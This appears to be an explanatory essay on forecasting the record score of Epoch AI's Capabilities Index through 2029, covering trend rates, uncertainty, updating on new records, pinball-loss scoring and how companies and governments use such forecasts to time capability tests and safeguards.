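Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data, gives a newer record score of 174. But Epoch AI switched to a new statistical method for the index on 4 November 2026, according to its *Our latest work*, so part of the seven-point rise could come from that change.

This is hard to rule out because the sources disagree about GPT-4's score. In the data Epoch AI used in September, the March 2023 version scored 126 and the June 2023 version 122, but Globaia gives 122 for March. Either the new method lowered the March version's score, or somebody confused the two versions. The example therefore starts from 167, which was measured with the old method, like the growth rates below. Anyone who trusts the newer figure can add 7 points to every forecast and count from that figure's date.

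The question also needs a rule for future changes in how the index is calculated. A simple rule is to forecast the gain over GPT-6 Astra, taking both scores from the version of the index current at the deadline. If Epoch AI rescores GPT-6 Astra at 170 and the record in September 2027 is 186, the gain is 16 points and the forecast is scored as if the record were 183.

### Three rates and their weights

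The slow rate, 8 points a year, is Epoch AI's figure for the pace before April 2024, and the middle rate, 15 points, is its figure for the pace since then. The slow rate depends partly on scores from before 2023, which Epoch AI says to treat with caution. Using only later scores, it found 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The fast rate, 22 points, is an assumption. It is about one and a half times the recent pace, slightly more than METR found for all developers together.

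| Rate | Record in September 2027 | Weight | Record in September 2029 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points a year | 175 | 15% | 191 | 25% |
| 15 points a year | 182 | 60% | 212 | 45% |
| 22 points a year | 189 | 25% | 233 | 30% |

The middle rate gets most of the weight for 2027 because the causes of the trend can't change much in a year. Both outer rates get more weight for 2029.

### Adding error around each rate

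Even if the pace is 15 points a year, the record won't be exactly 182 in September 2027, because new records arrive in jumps and the scores are uncertain. The 90 percent interval for Claude Fable 5, the record holder before GPT-6 Astra, ran from 159 to 166. Epoch AI's prediction band for January 2027 is about 10 points wide, which implies a standard deviation of about 3 points.

The true pace could also lie between the three rates. Giving each rate a standard deviation of 3 points a year covers most of the values in between. This adds 3 points of error after one year and 9 after three. Combining these with the 3 points of scatter, by taking the square root of the sum of the squares, gives a total error of 4.2 points after one year and 9.5 after three.

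The probability that the record is below some value x is then

P(record < x) = Σ wᵢ × Φ((x − mᵢ) / s)

where wᵢ is the weight of each rate, mᵢ is the record it leads to, s is the total error and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below the number in brackets. For x = 213 in September 2029, the sum is 0.25 × 0.99 + 0.45 × 0.54 + 0.30 × 0.02, or about 0.50, so 213 is the median. Trying other values of x gives the rest of the forecast:

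| | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | 175 | 183 | 191 |
| September 2029 | 188 | 213 | 237 |

The range is 16 points wide after one year and 49 after three. Other weights give:

| Weights (slow / middle / fast) | 2027: 10%, 50%, 90% | 2029: 10%, 50%, 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 173, 182, 191 | 186, 212, 238 |
| 10 / 80 / 10 | 175, 182, 189 | 195, 212, 229 |
| 50 / 40 / 10 | 171, 179, 188 | 183, 202, 227 |
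| 10 / 40 / 50 | 176, 185, 193 | 197, 222, 241 |

The two people in the last two rows disagree strongly about weights, but their medians for 2027 are only 6 points apart, less than the width of either person's range. Their medians for 2029 are 20 points apart, so the weights are worth arguing about mainly for the longer forecast.

### What 45 points would mean

At the middle rate, the record rises by 45 points in three years. That is slightly more than the progress from the first version of GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, which scored 41 points higher. On Globaia's figures, the current record is 52 points above GPT-4, which is slightly more than the forecast rise.

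A second way to translate the forecast is to convert it into benchmark scores. The result depends on the benchmark's slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives two examples. On WeirdML, a model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20 to 80 percent. On ARC-AGI, it needs only about 13. For two invented benchmarks with those slopes, both hard enough that a model with an ECI of 190 would score 50 percent, the forecast for 2029 gives:

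| ECI | Score with WeirdML's slope | Score with ARC-AGI's slope |
|---|---|---|
| 167 (GPT-6 Astra) | 14% | 1% |
| 188 (10% value) | 46% | 40% |
| 213 (median) | 86% | 99% |
| 237 (90% value) | 98% | over 99% |

The second benchmark would not distinguish the median outcome from a very fast one. Someone choosing tests today for use in 2029 should include some with a difficulty well above 190 or with a gentle slope.

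### Abilities that the index leaves out

The forecast can't show which particular abilities will appear. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its field. A high score doesn't guarantee useful work either. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest ECI.

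Some abilities need their own measurements. Epoch AI found that American adults could identify images from early Midjourney models as AI-generated about 71 percent of the time, but only 54 percent of the time for models released since 2025. Guessing would give 50 percent, so this test can show little further improvement, and a forecast about image generation would need a harder one.

For an ability that matters to a decision, the forecaster can add a milestone and link it to the index. Take the earlier example of whether METR's staff would judge at least 20 of 100 AI-designed evaluations useful, now with a deadline of September 2029. A panel could estimate the chance for different levels of the index:

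| Record in September 2029 | Probability of that record | Chance of the milestone in that case |
|---|---|---|
| Below 200 | 25% | 30% |
| 200 to 225 | 47% | 60% |
| Above 225 | 28% | 85% |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives about 60 percent. The panel's estimates are invented, but the table separates two reasons to doubt the milestone that people often mix up. One person may expect slow progress, while another may think even a very capable model would be bad at designing evaluations.

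For now, people rather than AI systems should make the estimates in the last column. Astral Codex Ten, a blog, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute, who were preparing a better test, thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

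A forecaster can at least estimate how often surprises happen, meaning important abilities that nobody thought to ask about. Before each major release, a testing team could list the abilities it plans to check, and afterward it could count the important ones that turned up outside the list. If two of the last eight releases had at least one, the rate is 25 percent per release. With four releases expected in the coming year, the chance of at least one surprise is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68 percent. The forecast should state that figure on a separate line. The team can use it to decide how much testing time to leave unassigned and how quickly it must be able to respond.

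Eight releases are a small sample. The figure is also more likely to be too low than too high, because some surprises haven't been found yet.

### Weighing the trend against experts

The weights in the example already reflect judgement. If a panel's opinion helped to set them, averaging the result with the same panel's forecast would count that opinion twice. If a panel made its forecast separately, a forecaster can combine that forecast with the trend by averaging the probabilities.

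Suppose such a panel gives a 4 percent chance that the record will be above 190 in September 2027 and a 10 percent chance that it will be above 225 in September 2029. The trend-based forecast gives 12 and 28 percent. For the one-year forecast, it is reasonable to give the trend 80 percent of the weight, which produces a combined probability of about 10 percent. For the three-year forecast, the trend might get 60 percent of the weight, which produces about 21 percent. Experts get more weight in the longer forecast because they may know of reasons for the trend to break, and because the trend lines disagree by then. The trend still gets more than half the weight because panels have often underestimated progress.

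Whether to correct for that habit depends on its cause, and Astral Codex Ten describes two explanations. Some experts see the underestimates from 2022 to 2026 as a single large error, because AI abilities tend to rise together, and expect later forecasts to be more accurate. Others suspect that the usual method of good forecasters, which is to start from how often something has happened before and adjust slightly, fails in this field. A big idea such as scaling laws may have been a better guide to AI.

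If the first explanation is right, raising every expert forecast by a fixed amount will overshoot as soon as progress slows. If the second is right, expert forecasts will stay too low until the experts change their method. We can't yet tell from the record which is right. One of the blog's examples is also unsettled. Forecasters gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026, and OpenAI claims a proof, but no one outside the company has yet confirmed it.

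A safer approach is to convert the experts' forecast into a growth rate and ask for a reason. A panel median of 176 for September 2027 implies 9 points a year, 40 percent below the recent pace. If the panel cites a shortage of chips or a long pause in its written reasons, the forecaster can check those claims and move weight to the slow rate. If the panel offers only a general feeling that progress can't go on like this, the weights should stay where they are.

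Asking an AI system to take a different view doesn't solve the problem. According to the institute's experts, a system told to assume rapid progress just gives higher numbers on every AI question, without working out what rapid progress would imply.

### When to update

A new record on the same version of the index should change both the starting value and the weights. Suppose the record reaches 178 in March 2027. After six months, the total error around each rate is about 3.4 points. How well each rate explains the new score is proportional to e^(−z²/2), where z is the distance between the expected and actual records, divided by that error:

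| Rate | Expected record in March 2027 | Old weight | Relative likelihood of 178 | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points a year | 171 | 25% | 0.11 | 5% |
| 15 points a year | 174.5 | 45% | 0.58 | 44% |
| 22 points a year | 178 | 30% | 1.00 | 51% |

Each new weight is the old weight times the likelihood, divided by the sum of these products across all three rows. The average forecast for September 2029 rises from 213 to about 224. About 3 points of the increase come from the higher starting value, and the rest from the new weights.

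This calculation assumes that each pace, once established, lasts until 2029. One good half-year is too little evidence for that assumption, and the method Ho and colleagues used to detect accelerations often produced false positives. Until a second developer's models are also ahead of the trend, a cautious forecaster could move the weights only halfway, which would give an average forecast of about 220.

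The reported record of 174 is a good example of evidence that a forecaster should wait to use. It is near the top of Epoch AI's predicted range for early December, 165 to 175, so it would fit the recent pace even if the method hadn't changed. The forecaster still needs GPT-6 Astra's score under the new method, and can make the comparison in a minute once that score is available.

Evidence about what drives progress can also justify changing a forecast before a new record appears. In November, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold. This does not yet support the slow rate. Two quarters of much slower spending growth would support it, although the effect on models might take a year to appear. A record on one benchmark or a company's promise for next year is usually too weak to justify changing the forecast.

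It helps to choose triggers in advance, so that nobody can explain them away later. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners revise any scenario that assumes slow progress if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if they substantially automate more than half of AI research. The second trigger needs a definition of "substantially" first, because companies and outsiders could easily disagree about what it means.

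### Scoring a quantile forecast

For quantile forecasts, forecasters use the pinball loss instead of the Brier score. If q is the forecast for a quantile τ, such as 0.9 for the 90 percent value, and y is the outcome, then

loss = τ × (y − q) if y is at least q

loss = (1 − τ) × (q − y) if y is below q

A lower loss is better. At the 90 percent value, each point by which the outcome exceeds the forecast adds 0.9 to the loss, while each point by which it falls short adds only 0.1. The expected loss is therefore lowest when the outcome is nine times as likely to fall below the forecast as to exceed it. This is the definition of the 90 percent value, so exaggerating in either direction raises the expected loss.

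Suppose the record in September 2027 is 190, and a second forecaster had the same median as the example but a much narrower range:

| Quantile | Example forecast | Loss | Narrow forecast | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 175 | 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 | 181 | 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 |
| 50% | 183 | 0.5 × 7 = 3.5 | 183 | 0.5 × 7 = 3.5 |
| 90% | 191 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 185 | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 |
| Total | | 5.1 | | 8.9 |

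If the record had been exactly 183, the narrow forecast would have won 0.4 to 1.6. The score rewards confidence when it is justified, so nobody can do well over many questions just by giving huge ranges.

A total loss of 5.1 is informative only when compared with the loss from another forecast. Extending the middle rate and giving 182 for all three quantiles would have produced a loss of 12.0, and forecasting no change would have produced a loss of 34.5. Dividing a forecaster's loss by the loss from one of these simple rules also allows averaging over questions with different units, such as ECI points and hours. Recording a forecast for every six months along the way is also useful, because a forecaster learns almost nothing from waiting until 2029 for a single score.

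### What companies and governments do with the numbers

Developers' safety frameworks set out which dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Companies need forecasts for these frameworks because a model can gain an ability between tests. The first versions tied the tests to effective compute. Anthropic's of September 2023 required a test after every fourfold increase, OpenAI's of December 2023 after every doubling, and Google DeepMind's of May 2024 aimed for one after every sixfold increase. In October 2024 Anthropic added informal forecasts of how much the results could rise before the next round through further training and better capability elicitation. The companies have since revised their frameworks, so these intervals are historical examples.

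The ECI gives a rough idea of how much a model could improve in such an interval. If a tenfold increase in effective compute adds 15 points, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, then a doubling adds 4.5 points, a fourfold increase adds 9 and a sixfold increase adds 12. Suppose a company expects a dangerous ability to appear at an ECI of 200 and tests after every fourfold increase. It should start preparing when a model reaches 191, or about 188 if it also allows 3 points for errors in the score. At the middle rate, that is roughly ten months' warning.

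Anthropic has already used a version of the index for this kind of monitoring. It adopted the method to track progress over time in its safety evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes by an outsider.

Forecasting too little progress causes different problems from forecasting too much. A company that underestimates progress may end up with a dangerous model and no safeguards, and some of the possible harm, such as a stolen model or an attack, can't be undone. A company that prepares for fast progress that doesn't come wastes money and delays products. If a government makes the same mistake, people may ignore its next warning.

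These costs determine how likely an outcome has to be before it is worth acting on. Suppose safeguards for a model with an ECI above 225 cost $10 million to prepare, and not having them when such a model arrives would cost $100 million. Preparing makes sense if the chance of such a model is above 10 percent. The example forecast gives 28 percent for September 2029. In the table above, the weights most pessimistic about progress give 11 percent and the most optimistic give 43 percent, so all three forecasters should prepare even if they still disagree about the probability. If preparing cost $40 million, the threshold would be 40 percent and the decision would depend on the choice of weights.

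Sarma and colleagues point out that a government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast may reach opposite decisions because they weigh security against innovation differently. They also note that a decision-maker who knows an event has a 20 percent chance of happening still knows little about whether a given policy would change that chance. They recommend asking conditional questions, such as how far a forecast would move under a different investment plan. For a government considering limits on data centres, the forecaster could produce one set of weights with the limits and another without.

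They want planners to use forecasts mainly to choose which scenarios to prepare for. That works well three years ahead, where the range of outcomes is wide. One year ahead, it would waste information, since a company scheduling its tests for 2027 can use the probabilities directly.

### A checklist, applied to Epoch AI's trend line

Epoch AI's chart of the ECI record includes a forecast. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to 13 record-setting models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and extended it to 1 January 2027. The line reaches 170 on that date, with a 90 percent prediction interval of 166 to 176.

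| Question to ask | Answer for Epoch AI's forecast |
|---|---|
| What exactly is the quantity? | The score of the next model to set a record. The record on a given day is usually about a point lower, because new records came only every 53 days on average. |
| Can anyone settle it? | Only with difficulty. The method changed in November, so someone would have to score the newest models with the old one. |
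| Where does the starting value come from? | Epoch AI's own index, with published scores and uncertainty for nearly every model. |
| Which period does the trend cover, and who chose it? | The period since the first reasoning models. Epoch AI chose it after seeing the faster progress, though it had separate evidence for a break in the trend. |
| What does the range include? | Uncertainty in the scores and in the fitted line, and the scatter of models around it. It leaves out a change of pace. |
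| Does it consider causes? | Only by separating reasoning models from earlier ones. It makes no allowance for pauses or changes in computing power. |
| Has the method passed a test on past data? | Epoch AI reports none for this line. A similar forecast by Ho and colleagues came out slightly too low after a year. |
| Who made it, and what might they gain? | A research organisation that publishes its data and method. It also runs the index, so it could be slow to notice the index's faults. |
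| How has it done so far? | GPT-6 Astra's 167 was inside the interval for its release date, which ran from 162 to 171. |
| Do people claim more for it than it supports? | They would if they read it as a forecast of useful work, given how the top models did on Epoch AI's own tasks. |

The forecast is good for its length. It covers only four months, which leaves little time for the pace to change, and a reader can reproduce nearly all of it from the published data. Its main weakness arose later, when Epoch AI changed the index before the forecast period ended.

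Extending the same line to September 2029 would give about 208, close to the example's median of 213, but the interval would be much too narrow. A better three-year forecast would keep the line as the middle case and add a faster and a slower rate.
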